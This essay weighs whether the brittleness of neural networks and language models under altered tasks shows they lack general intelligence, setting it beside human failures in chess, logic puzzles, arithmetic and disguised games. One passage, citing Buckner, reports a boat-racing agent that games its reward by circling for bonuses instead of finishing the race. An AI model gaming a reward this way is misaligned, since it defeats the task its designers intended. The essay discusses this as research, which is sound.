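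The first of these results rests on only one position, but together with the earlier experiment it suggests that strong players check a familiar answer before they give it. They overlook a better answer when the familiar one is good enough, but they rarely accept a familiar one that doesn't work. The language models that answered altered riddles as if they were the originals did accept familiar answers that didn't work.

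### Experts under new rules

Changing the rules of a game can disrupt experts more than novices. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under modified rules. Experts still played better than novices, but they had more trouble adapting to deep changes in the game's structure. Superficial changes disrupted the novices more. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes similar experiments on tax law, in which new rules interfered with experienced practitioners' reasoning, while students learned them quickly.

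Bilalić and colleagues argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which nobody is yet an expert, so they do not think the experiment shows that experts are inflexible. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to language models. If a bridge player has not mastered bridge with different rules, then GPT-4 had not mastered addition in base 9, and its errors there were more failures of transfer than failures at something it already knew how to do. Like GPT-4, the bridge experts kept part of their advantage, since they still beat people with less experience.

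### The same problem in a different story

People misapplied old methods in the cases so far, but they also fail to use methods they know on problems those methods would solve. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

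Some participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that approach along different roads and attack together. According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10% of people solved the tumour problem without the story and 30% solved it after reading the story. When the researchers also gave them a hint to use the story, 75% to 92% succeeded. Bauernschmidt later repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

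Most people could therefore apply the general's method but didn't think of it, so their performance without the hint badly understated their competence. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 also understated its competence, since accuracy more than doubled when the prompt contained worked examples. The comparison is imperfect because worked examples show how to do the task, whereas the hint only pointed people to the story about the general.

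The tumour problem also differs from the fortress story in almost everything a reader would notice, so the change is larger than renaming a variable. Failing to see that two such different stories have something in common is weak evidence about how people would handle a problem they recognise as nearly the same.

A problem's story affects how hard it is to solve. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments (summarised in Davies, 2003), participants had to solve the fortress problem themselves, and 49% thought of dividing the army. Far fewer people think of dividing the rays without help, perhaps because armies split up more often than beams do.

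The psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon measured such differences more exactly in 1985. They wrote stories about monsters holding globes, based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In some versions the monsters passed the globes to each other, and in others they made the globes grow or shrink. Every position and legal move in one version had an exact counterpart in the others, so a solution to one could be translated into a solution to the rest.

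The hardest version still took people about 16 times as long as the easiest, mainly because of the demands on memory. With real discs, a player can see which moves are legal, but the monster stories require people to remember unfamiliar rules and apply them to imagined objects. People tended to solve a puzzle quickly once they could plan two moves ahead, but they took much longer to reach that stage when the rules were hard to remember. Memory may also partly explain why people could solve simple letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet but did much worse on more complicated ones.

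This result shows that a change can make a problem much harder for people without altering its structure. It isn't brittleness, because the participants had not mastered one version before they tried another. For people as well as agents, the size of a change depends on how they take in the task. Some Atari agents failed when researchers reordered a list of objects that no human player would see.

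### Playing cards and coconuts

The best-known case of people reasoning well in one setting and badly in another is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes both versions. In the abstract version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

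The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter on the back of a 3. Even mathematics students and professional mathematicians scored below 50% in one study.

In the everyday version, each card stands for a person, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people choose correctly, by checking the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

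The two rules have the same logic, but familiarity may not be the only difference between the tasks. With the drinking rule, people look for someone breaking a rule they already accept, whereas with the letters and numbers they have to decide whether the rule is true. Some of the improvement may come from having a clearer question. Either way, people who find the drinking version easy do not apply the same reasoning to the letters and numbers, although it would give them the answer.

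How well people do arithmetic can also depend on the setting. In 1985, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods in the streets and markets of Recife, Brazil. Interviewers posed as customers and asked what their purchases would cost. The children answered 98% of these questions correctly. On a later test based on the same problems, they got 74% right when the problem came with a short story and 37% right when it was given as a calculation with no story.

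One boy sold coconuts for 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer wanted four, he started from the price of three, 105, added 30 and then 5, and correctly said 140. On the test, he worked out 35 × 4 by the method he had learned at school and got 200. He multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20 and carried the 2, but he added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of afterwards.

The boy used one method at the market, which he had mastered, and another on paper, which he had not. He also accepted an answer of 200 for a purchase that he would surely have known cost less, so his knowledge of coconut prices didn't help him check his sum. Five children are too few to show how common this is, and some of them may have been nervous about a test. But the change from a price to a sum with the same numbers is as small as many of the changes that lower language models' scores.

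### A video game without familiar objects

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people depend on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door, and they told players nothing about the goal. They then changed how the game looked but kept the layout and shortest route the same. In another version, they changed how the ladders worked. They recruited 120 new players for each version.

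| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6.0 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Matching platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
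| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and the average time of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

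Knowing what particular objects mean, for instance that keys open doors, helped players less than more basic expectations did. Players did worst when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. Infants acquire such expectations early and seem to have some notion of an object by two months.

The researchers also compared people with a deep reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the ordinary version and 6,500 to finish a disguised one. The agent, which generated its own reward for exploring, took about 4 million actions on each. The disguise didn't slow the agent because it wasn't using prior knowledge of keys or ladders.

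This result doesn't show that the agent is more robust than people, because the agent learned each version from scratch. The experiment measured how fast it learned, not how well a trained agent copes with a change. Agents trained on ordinary Atari games often did worse when researchers replaced the pictures of the objects. The human players hadn't mastered the original game either. Someone who had already finished it would know the layout and might manage the disguised version quite well.

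The experiment shows that people's speed on a new game depends largely on knowledge they bring to it. They could still use this knowledge in the altered Atari games on which most people's scores rose, because those games contained recognisable objects that moved in sensible ways. But the knowledge the disguise made unusable can't fully explain the gap between people and the agent, because people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the agent even in the disguised game. They still knew that arrow keys move a character, that things fall, and that games have goals, and they may also learn more from each attempt.

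Two smaller observations show the limits of this knowledge. The researchers made an even harder version by reversing gravity and scrambling the keys. They had played an earlier version hundreds of times but still found this one extremely hard to finish. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward because it bumped into rewards hidden in the empty space. The players had used the princess as a shortcut, relying on a cue that marks the goal in most games but didn't lead to the best result in this one.

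### The same instructions for people and models

None of these experiments gave people and language models the same changes. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave both the same altered instructions for sorting short texts. The tasks included rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. The researchers reordered the possible answers, replaced them with other labels or a numerical scale, added typing errors or capitals, or asked people to take care.

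Neither task has a single right answer, so the researchers measured how far each change shifted the spread of answers. If P is the share of each answer under the original instructions and Q the share under the altered ones, their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½·H(P) − ½·H(Q)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, which is larger when the answers are more evenly spread. The result is zero if the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they overlap less.

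The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for five language models (0.22). But each human figure rests on only ten answers per text, compared with 100 for each model. Ten people will rarely produce the same proportions as ten others, even with identical instructions, so much of the human figure is probably due to chance. The standard deviation of the divergence across sets of instructions is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models were much more sensitive to which change the researchers made.

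Li and colleagues also tested whether each change affected people. Eight of 18 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. New labels had the strongest effect, as they did on the models. Typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than models, but people still rated offensiveness differently when the labels ran from most to least offensive, and they chose different emotions when the emotion names contained typing errors. Some of the eight results may be false positives, because the test treated the texts as independent although each person judged 20 of them, so one unusual participant could influence many results.

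Some of the effect of new labels is also unavoidable. Someone who can choose from seven numbers instead of five phrases has to answer differently, even if their opinion of the text hasn't changed. The similarity between people and models on new labels is therefore less informative than the difference between them on typing errors and label order, because those changes leave the choices the same.

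The models were small or fairly old, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the largest was the most stable. Romanou and colleagues found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, still lose accuracy when questions contain typos, but they didn't test people on those questions. It is therefore still uncertain how much the best current models differ from people on this kind of change.

### Logic and belief

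Lampinen and colleagues compared people and models on logic problems whose content either supported the right answer or conflicted with it. One task used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one example, the premises are that all students read and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. In another, professors replace the essay writers, and the conclusion is that some students are professors.

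Both arguments are invalid because the readers who write essays in the first, or who are professors in the second, might not include any students. But people accept the first much more often because they believe its conclusion. In an earlier experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

The language models, which included versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, made the same kind of error. Both people and models were more accurate when the conclusion was believable and the argument valid, or when the conclusion was unbelievable and the argument invalid. The syllogisms that people found hardest also tended to be hard for the models, even after the researchers allowed for whether belief and logic agreed. On the much easier task of reversing a comparison such as "puddles are bigger than seas", both did well and content had little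 effect on accuracy.

On Wason's card task, people had to choose exactly two of four cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six, and overall they did no better than that. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only when the rule was realistic. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules, and they were generally more accurate than people.

People and models made different errors, however. People tended to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule, such as D and 3. The models did this less often and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Similar scores can come from different ways of reaching an answer. Some of the difference depended on how the researchers turned the models' probabilities into choices, and under another scoring method the models' errors looked more human.

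Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the similarity. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or both people and models may have learned that believable conclusions are usually true. The second explanation would make the error a side effect of a sensible habit, like the bias towards likely answers that McCoy and colleagues found in language models. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. The models tested are several generations old and did not reason at length before answering, so newer ones may be less affected.

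### Recovering after a failure

People and networks differ more clearly in what happens after a method fails. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009), Crooks and McNeil gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems, then Luchins's five test problems.

| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method on both tests 1 and 2 | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
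| Solved test 3 | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Simple method on both tests 4 and 5 | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

After ten practice problems, none of the students used the simple method on both of the first two tests. All of them then solved test 3, where the long method failed. That one problem changed how most of them worked, and 60% used the simple method on both of the problems that followed. Each group had only about 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall trend is clear.

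More practice made people less flexible. After 40 practice problems, fewer than half solved test 3, and most of them kept using the long method afterwards. Repeating one method made people faster at the original problems but worse at the changed one, which casts doubt on the assumption that someone who has mastered a task will cope with a variant of it. Practice on varied problems might not have this effect, just as networks do better on new levels of a game after training on many different levels.

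Chess players also recovered, but more slowly, because the familiar idea kept distracting them after it had stopped being useful. All the Candidate Masters found the three-move win once the smothered mate was impossible, but those who had already seen the first position took 78 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for others who saw only the second position.

Recovery is easier on the jar problems because anyone who tries the long method on test 3 can see that it leaves the wrong amount of water. People get no such sign of failure from Wason's cards or the syllogisms, and they make the same mistakes repeatedly. They get no sign from altered riddles either, but most people answered those correctly on the first try, so people do not always need to fail before they notice a change.

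Many tests give networks no chance to recover, either because the network has almost no memory, like the Atari agents, or because each try starts afresh. Language models can recover during a test if they have a record of what happened, as the best systems did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But unless a harness saves that record, a model with frozen weights loses what it learned when the conversation ends, while a person may remember it the next day.

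A fairer comparison would give a language model the whole series of jar problems in one conversation, with the same practice people get. Solving test 3 would show that it can abandon a method that fails. Its answers to tests 4 and 5 would show whether it had learned to look for a simpler method or, like many of Luchins's students, went back to the old one as soon as it worked again.

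## Does brittleness show that networks lack general intelligence?

Brittleness can show that a network lacks a particular ability if the test gave that ability a fair chance to appear. Concluding that the network lacks general intelligence takes further assumptions. Experiments have shown that many networks fail variants of tasks they had mastered, but each later step in the argument can be wrong.

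### Small for whom?

People's judgment of whether a change is small can reflect the limits of their own senses. Some alterations to a picture are invisible to people but make a network misclassify it, and some researchers took this as a sign that people and networks process information very differently. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that a network receives the exact numbers in the image file, while a person sees the picture on a screen, through eyes that blur it. Some of the alterations are too small to change what an ordinary screen shows, so they never reach a person's eyes.

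Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searching for alterations that still fooled them. When they altered a picture of a cat until the networks labelled it a dog, it gained features that looked like a dog's to people too. People who saw it briefly also called it a dog, so at least part of the original difference between networks and people had come from the eye.

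In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) goes further and suggests that the networks' answers to such pictures may not be mistakes. He cites experiments in which networks trained only on altered images did well on ordinary ones, so the patterns they had learned must carry real information. But a shortcut also carries real information, because a pattern that people can't see may predict which photographs show cats without being what makes something a cat.

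A change to a task can be small even if it alters most of the network's input, as long as it doesn't remove or hide anything the network needs. When researchers shifted the whole picture in Pong, nearly every number in the agent's input changed, which explains why it failed. But the ball and paddles were all still visible, and an agent that had learned how they relate would have had everything it needed.

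It is often impossible to tell how new a variant is to a language model. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study of shuffled alphabets, had earlier remarked that an Atari agent could not cope with a moved paddle. Revisiting that remark in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says language models are "trained on everything", so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything, and she doesn't know how to discuss transfer in such a case. A model may therefore succeed on a variant only because it had seen similar ones, or fail because the variant was rarer than it looked.

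### Could the test have hidden the ability?

Firestone's main argument relies on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported things to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

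A failed test is therefore evidence against competence only to the extent that a competent system would have passed. In terms of odds,

odds that the ability is missing, after a failure = odds before × P(failure | ability missing) / P(failure | ability present)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system without the ability would fail the test 90% of the time. If a system with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the tested system lacks the ability by 18. If the test is so awkward that a system with the ability would fail 60% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

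Firestone suggests several ways to make tests fairer, including giving machines human limits, as the retina experiment did, and giving people the limits of machines. For example, some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that the picture showed nothing. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

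A fair test of people and networks sometimes has to use different materials for each. One study found that people's accuracy at recognising an object in a small patch of a photograph drops suddenly when the patch shrinks past a certain size, while networks' accuracy declines gradually. This suggested that networks have a fundamentally different kind of vision, but the researchers had chosen the patches using people's responses. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches using a network's responses, the network's accuracy also dropped suddenly.

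Firestone also discusses how many image networks answer "elephant" when given a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the object, and those networks answered "cat". The experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to use shape. Firestone goes further and concludes that the original networks could have used shape all along but had no reason to. The experiment doesn't show this, because the networks that answered "cat" had been trained differently. A trained network's brittleness can therefore be good evidence about that network but poor evidence about deep learning in general.

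One failure remained after all of Firestone's checks. Nine convolutional networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone compares the networks to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who never learned the grammar of sign language, even though signing doesn't require a vocal tract suited to speech.

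However, deeper networks later did well on pictures of this kind, though they still failed when the outlines were thicker. Even a fair test can't show that similar networks are unable to learn an ability that the tested ones lack.

### Hidden abilities in language models

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the same distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under fair conditions and describe several things that can interfere.

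A test may demand a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two. Models often do better when their probabilities are compared, because answering the question also requires them to make judgments about language. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting through a shuffled alphabet as a similar extra demand, as Webb and colleagues did.

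A model may also fail because it lacks enough computation to finish the task. Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, in which someone needed larger jars because something was too big. With only a few internal steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more steps it correctly favoured "glow sticks".

Finally, one process inside a network can hide the effects of another. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A network could develop a general method while memorised answers still caused errors on new sums. Its scores improved once training had removed the memorised answers. Something similar may happen when a language model gives the famous answer to an altered riddle, although nobody has shown this inside a large model.

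One objection is that an ability is fragile if interference can suppress it so easily. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the general method inside the network and show that it works. This is a good reply about what the network contains but a weaker one about general intelligence, because flexibility in unfamiliar situations depends on using the right method even when a familiar one interferes.

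Researchers could also use this defence to excuse any failure. To use it fairly, they must name the obstacle, remove it, and show that the system then succeeds. GPT-4, for example, solved most one-step puzzles in a shuffled alphabet once it had access to code. Image-analysis programs only partly helped the models that failed ActiveVision, and those models still scored far below people.

### Judging machines by an idealised person

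The argument also requires that a person would cope with the variant, which researchers have often assumed without testing. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* notes that many tasks that look simple, such as bending a wire into a hook, prove surprisingly difficult when tested. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias of measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability.

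Buckner gives the example of reward hacking, which he attributes to the design of the rewards in both networks and people. A network trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses without finishing the race, and critics concluded that it had not understood the task. Human players of Fallout 4 have similarly spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few points, but nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game.

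However, a Fallout player who was asked to pursue the story instead could do so at once, while the boat agent would need more training to finish the race. Lake and colleagues proposed changing the goal in Frostbite, and doing the same here distinguishes the player from the agent, even though their behaviour looks equally odd.

Buckner also argues that people have had far more practice than we usually count. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so a baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes receives 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain may replay these experiences during sleep. Buckner thinks it would be fairer to count all this as tens of thousands of training examples than as one. Similarly, people can learn a new handwritten character from a single example only after years of reading and writing other characters.

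Someone who plays an altered Atari game well may owe much of that success to years of experience with falling objects and other games, which makes the success weaker evidence of general intelligence. Using that experience is still intelligent, since applying relevant knowledge to a new situation is much of what we mean by intelligence. But a network may fail because it has learned too little about the world rather than because it lacks some special mechanism. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the difference, though, because people still learned a disguised video game far faster than a network did.

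Tests designed for people also assume that skills go together, as they usually do in humans. According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that when a person does one sophisticated thing, we can reasonably expect them to do many others, but that we can't expect this of a machine. The same reasoning applies to failure. If an expert Pong player could no longer hit the ball past a motionless opponent, we would suspect something was seriously wrong with them. If a network failed at the same task, we could infer much less about its other abilities.

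Buckner's defence doesn't address whether networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, combine familiar parts in new ways, or distinguish causes from correlations. He calls these open questions, and they are close to the ones that most concerned Lake and Marcus. His article shows that some popular comparisons are unfair, but it doesn't answer the strongest version of their argument.

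### How much robustness does general intelligence require?

Even if a fair test shows that a network lacks an ability that people have, the network may still be generally intelligent. That depends on how robust a generally intelligent system has to be. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, Mitchell said in early 2024 that reliably doing the right thing in a new situation was "the core of what understanding actually means".

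If "reliably" means always, people don't meet the standard. Chess masters miss a short win because they know a longer one, and most people fail Wason's card task when it uses letters and numbers. The standard therefore can't be a requirement for the kind of intelligence people have.

If it means "usually", someone has to decide which changes count, how often a system may fail, and how long it has to recover. One reasonable standard is that a system does about as well as people on the same changes, with the same opportunity to learn. The Atari agents with frozen weights clearly fall short of this standard. The best language models of late 2026 seem to meet it for many changes in wording. In ARC-AGI-3, they need fewer moves than a typical person when they can keep their reasoning. Models from mid-2026 fell far short of the standard on ActiveVision. Whether brittleness shows a lack of general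 intelligence therefore depends on the system and the kind of change.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these mixed results. Some think brittleness shows that networks lack something general intelligence requires, some think it will shrink as training improves, and some think machines have different strengths and weaknesses from humans. Others think the concept of general intelligence is too vague for the question to have an answer.

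### A missing ingredient

Lake and colleagues thought deep networks lacked causal models of the world, and Marcus thought they lacked explicit symbols and rules. In 2024, Mitchell emphasised abstraction, the ability to carry a concept into a new situation by analogy. Many researchers still believe something is missing. New Savanna's *The Paradox of Contemporary AI* (2026) lists Marcus, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, among those who consider existing architectures insufficient.

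In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell suggests that language models are inconsistent because of how they learn. They learn by predicting text, while people actively seek information, intervene in the world, have bodies, and care about the consequences of what they do. She quotes LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", however long its training.

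The best evidence for this position is that varied training has protected networks mostly against the kinds of change it included. CoinRun agents trained on thousands of levels still ran past the coin after researchers moved it. If they had learned what caused the reward, moving the coin should not have mattered.

Some of the evidence of brittleness is weaker than its defenders suggest. Mitchell's essay cites the Apple study of irrelevant clauses, but the large drops in accuracy disappeared when the test was re-run without ambiguous clauses.

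A more serious objection is that networks have acquired several of the supposedly missing ingredients through training. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own rules for unfamiliar games. Marcus counts this as a vindication, even though a trained network wrote the rules. Lake himself helped train an ordinary network that could combine familiar words in new ways.

Defenders can also reply that a system may do the same things as a person without understanding them in the same way. Mitchell writes that if AI systems have internal models of the world, those models "are not like ours". But Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating every difference in method as a deficiency. A network that adds numbers in an unfamiliar way can still have a general method for addition. To show that a network lacks an ingredient of general intelligence, critics have to show that the lack limits what the network can do.

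### A matter of degree

Critics of this view, including the blogger Scott Alexander, argue that networks become less brittle as they grow larger and learn from more varied data. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes, in a letter reprinted on his website, that Alexander believes each larger version of GPT will avoid the blunders that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found in the previous one.

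Later results broadly support this prediction. Newer models solved shuffled-alphabet puzzles that earlier ones had failed to solve, and the best now solve nearly all of them. The best models also did well on Humanity's First Exam, although its designers had kept only questions that earlier models got wrong. The exam is only limited support, though, because those earlier models may have got most of the questions right on most tries.

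Critics object that fixing old blunders doesn't show that a model will make fewer new ones. Pinker doubted Alexander's prediction because he agreed with Marcus and Davis that enormous training sets at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. Words and Objects' *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) similarly said that GPT-4o still struggled with the same challenges as earlier architectures. Sutskever, who has worked extensively on scaling, said in late 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and called the problem fundamental.

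Defenders can reply that the best models also do well on new, private questions and games, where developers could not have fixed failures one by one. Buckner adds that deep learning can improve in ways other than size. For instance, networks learn more efficiently from video when they treat successive views of an object as separate examples. In 2021, he saw little evidence that such gains had run out.

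Researchers could test this position most easily by writing new task variants for each generation of models and measuring the error rate on them. If the rate keeps falling on kinds of change that nobody anticipated, brittleness is a matter of degree. If it falls only on familiar kinds, the critics are right that training is covering more cases without removing the cause of the brittleness.

### A different shape

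The term "jagged intelligence" suggests that machines are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others that look similar, whereas "gap" suggests that they are some distance behind on a single scale. In people, Mitchell writes, "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but this doesn't hold for AI. Claude Haiku 5.5 fits her description, since it did far better on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than on the ARC-AGI-3 games, although poor memory in the harness may explain part of the difference.

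If abilities are this uneven, researchers can infer little about a network's other abilities from its success or failure on one variant. Mitchell therefore wants them to study AI as psychologists study babies and animals, with control experiments, new variations of each test and close attention to errors. Since 2024, she seems to have become less inclined to treat understanding as a single thing. In the Quanta interview, she said she was not sure there was any single notion of real understanding. She gave the example of a model that writes a coherent story but then fails, in strange ways, to answer questions about it, and so may understand along one dimension but not another.

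One objection is that people's performance is uneven too. The children who sold goods in Recife calculated prices almost perfectly at the market but struggled with the same sums on paper. The reply is that human unevenness is usually milder and easier to explain. People who score well on one part of an IQ test tend to score well on the others, which is why psychologists can summarise the scores with a single number.

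The bigger problem is that "jagged" describes a pattern of results without explaining it, so almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit. The idea becomes testable when someone predicts where networks will do well, for instance on tasks where training examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

Mitchell also discusses a more radical version, in which some scholars treat language models as cultural technologies comparable to writing, markets or libraries. On this view, asking whether a model has general intelligence is like asking whether a library does. The comparison fits a model that retrieves and rearranges what people have written, but it fits less well when a system works out the rules of a game it has never seen.

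### An ill-defined question

Pinker wrote his letter for a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson when GPT-3 was a leading language model. He argued that "the concept of 'general intelligence' is meaningless". He thought most definitions of artificial general intelligence were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A strategy that is intelligent for a basketball team trying to win would be stupid for one trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and predicted that the future will bring "better and better gadgets" instead of one all-purpose mind.

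If Pinker is right that there is no such thing as general intelligence, brittleness can't show that networks lack it. Brittleness can still show that a network achieves a goal in one environment but not in a slightly different one, which is often what matters in practice.

The best objection is that a concept can be useful without covering every possible problem. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks, and this definition is neither circular nor mystical. It also distinguishes a program that can only play chess from a person who can learn chess, bridge and bookkeeping. Pinker could reply that someone still has to choose the range of tasks and decide how to count previous experience, and that different choices would produce different rankings. This is true, but it shows only that claims about general intelligence must state their standard,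 not that they are meaningless.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, accepts the concept of general intelligence but doubts that tests can measure it. A system can pass a test with a general method or with one that works only for that test, so passing alone doesn't show which it used. He calls general intelligence an ill-structured problem, one with no fixed set of steps and no clear way to check progress. If he is right, no single benchmark can settle whether networks have general intelligence.

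### Theorems and coffee mugs

AI systems that solve famous mathematical problems but sometimes miscount objects in a picture are a hard case for all four positions. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, who interviewed Mitchell for Quanta, describes how AI solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution combined two parts of mathematics in a way that mathematicians had barely tried. Yet leading models still get some questions wrong on Humanity's First Exam, which asks, for example, how many of the front mugs in a picture are not steaming. These may not be the same models that solve open problems.

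The theorems are the hardest results to reconcile with the missing-ingredient view. Roitblat predicted that current models would not solve "insight problems" whose answers were not already known. His example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, leaving 62 squares to cover with 31 dominoes. Trying arrangements one by one would take a very long time. The insight is that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the two missing corners have the same colour, so the task is impossible. He thought models could repeat such an insight after reading it but could not produce a new one.

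The unit distance solution looks like a counterexample. Roitblat could answer that people chose the problem and stated it precisely, which he considers a large part of the work. Mitchell calls such a combination of ideas creative, but she wants to know how many wrong paths the system tried and how it recognised the right one. A very large search might produce a surprising connection with less insight than a mathematician would need. These are reasonable questions about the method, but they don't show that the prediction that models would fail was right.

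The mug errors also don't fit this view well, because misreading a picture is poor evidence that a model lacks causal models or abstraction. They fit better with Mitchell's suggestion that models lack people's ability to actively search for information when looking at something carefully.

Those who think brittleness is a matter of degree expected models to improve at mathematics and make fewer blunders, and leading models have done both. They must still explain why models are so much worse at vision than at mathematics, and why extra reasoning helps so little with pictures. They might answer that models have had less suitable training in examining pictures carefully. If so, the errors should become much rarer, even on new kinds of picture, once developers provide that training.

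The combination is least surprising to those who think machines have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Mitchell cites an old saying in AI that "easy things are hard and hard things are easy", but we can't use it to predict which easy things will be hard. A more precise version is that machines do best where examples are plentiful and answers can be checked. That correctly implies they will be better at mathematics than at counting mugs. It is harder to reconcile with results on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, for which models had fewer obvious examples, although outsiders can't tell how many similar games developers used in training.

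On Pinker's view, it isn't puzzling that a model that proves theorems can miscount mugs in a photograph, because the two tasks serve different goals and call for different abilities. But his view must also explain why the same models can write programs, translate languages and learn games. He could say that these tasks draw on much of the same information. Still, when one system serves so many goals, it is useful to ask how wide its range is and how well it performs at the edges of that range, which is close to what other people mean by general intelligence.

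Whether a system can tell that it may have miscounted the mugs may matter more than the miscount itself. A blind person can't count mugs in a photograph, and nobody takes this as evidence against their general intelligence, but they know they can't see the picture and can ask someone else. Mitchell writes that AI systems lack a sense of when to be confident about an answer. A model that miscounts and gives the number without expressing doubt has a problem with both perception and judging its own reliability. The exam measured only the wrong answers, so it can't show how often the models could have detected their own uncertainty.
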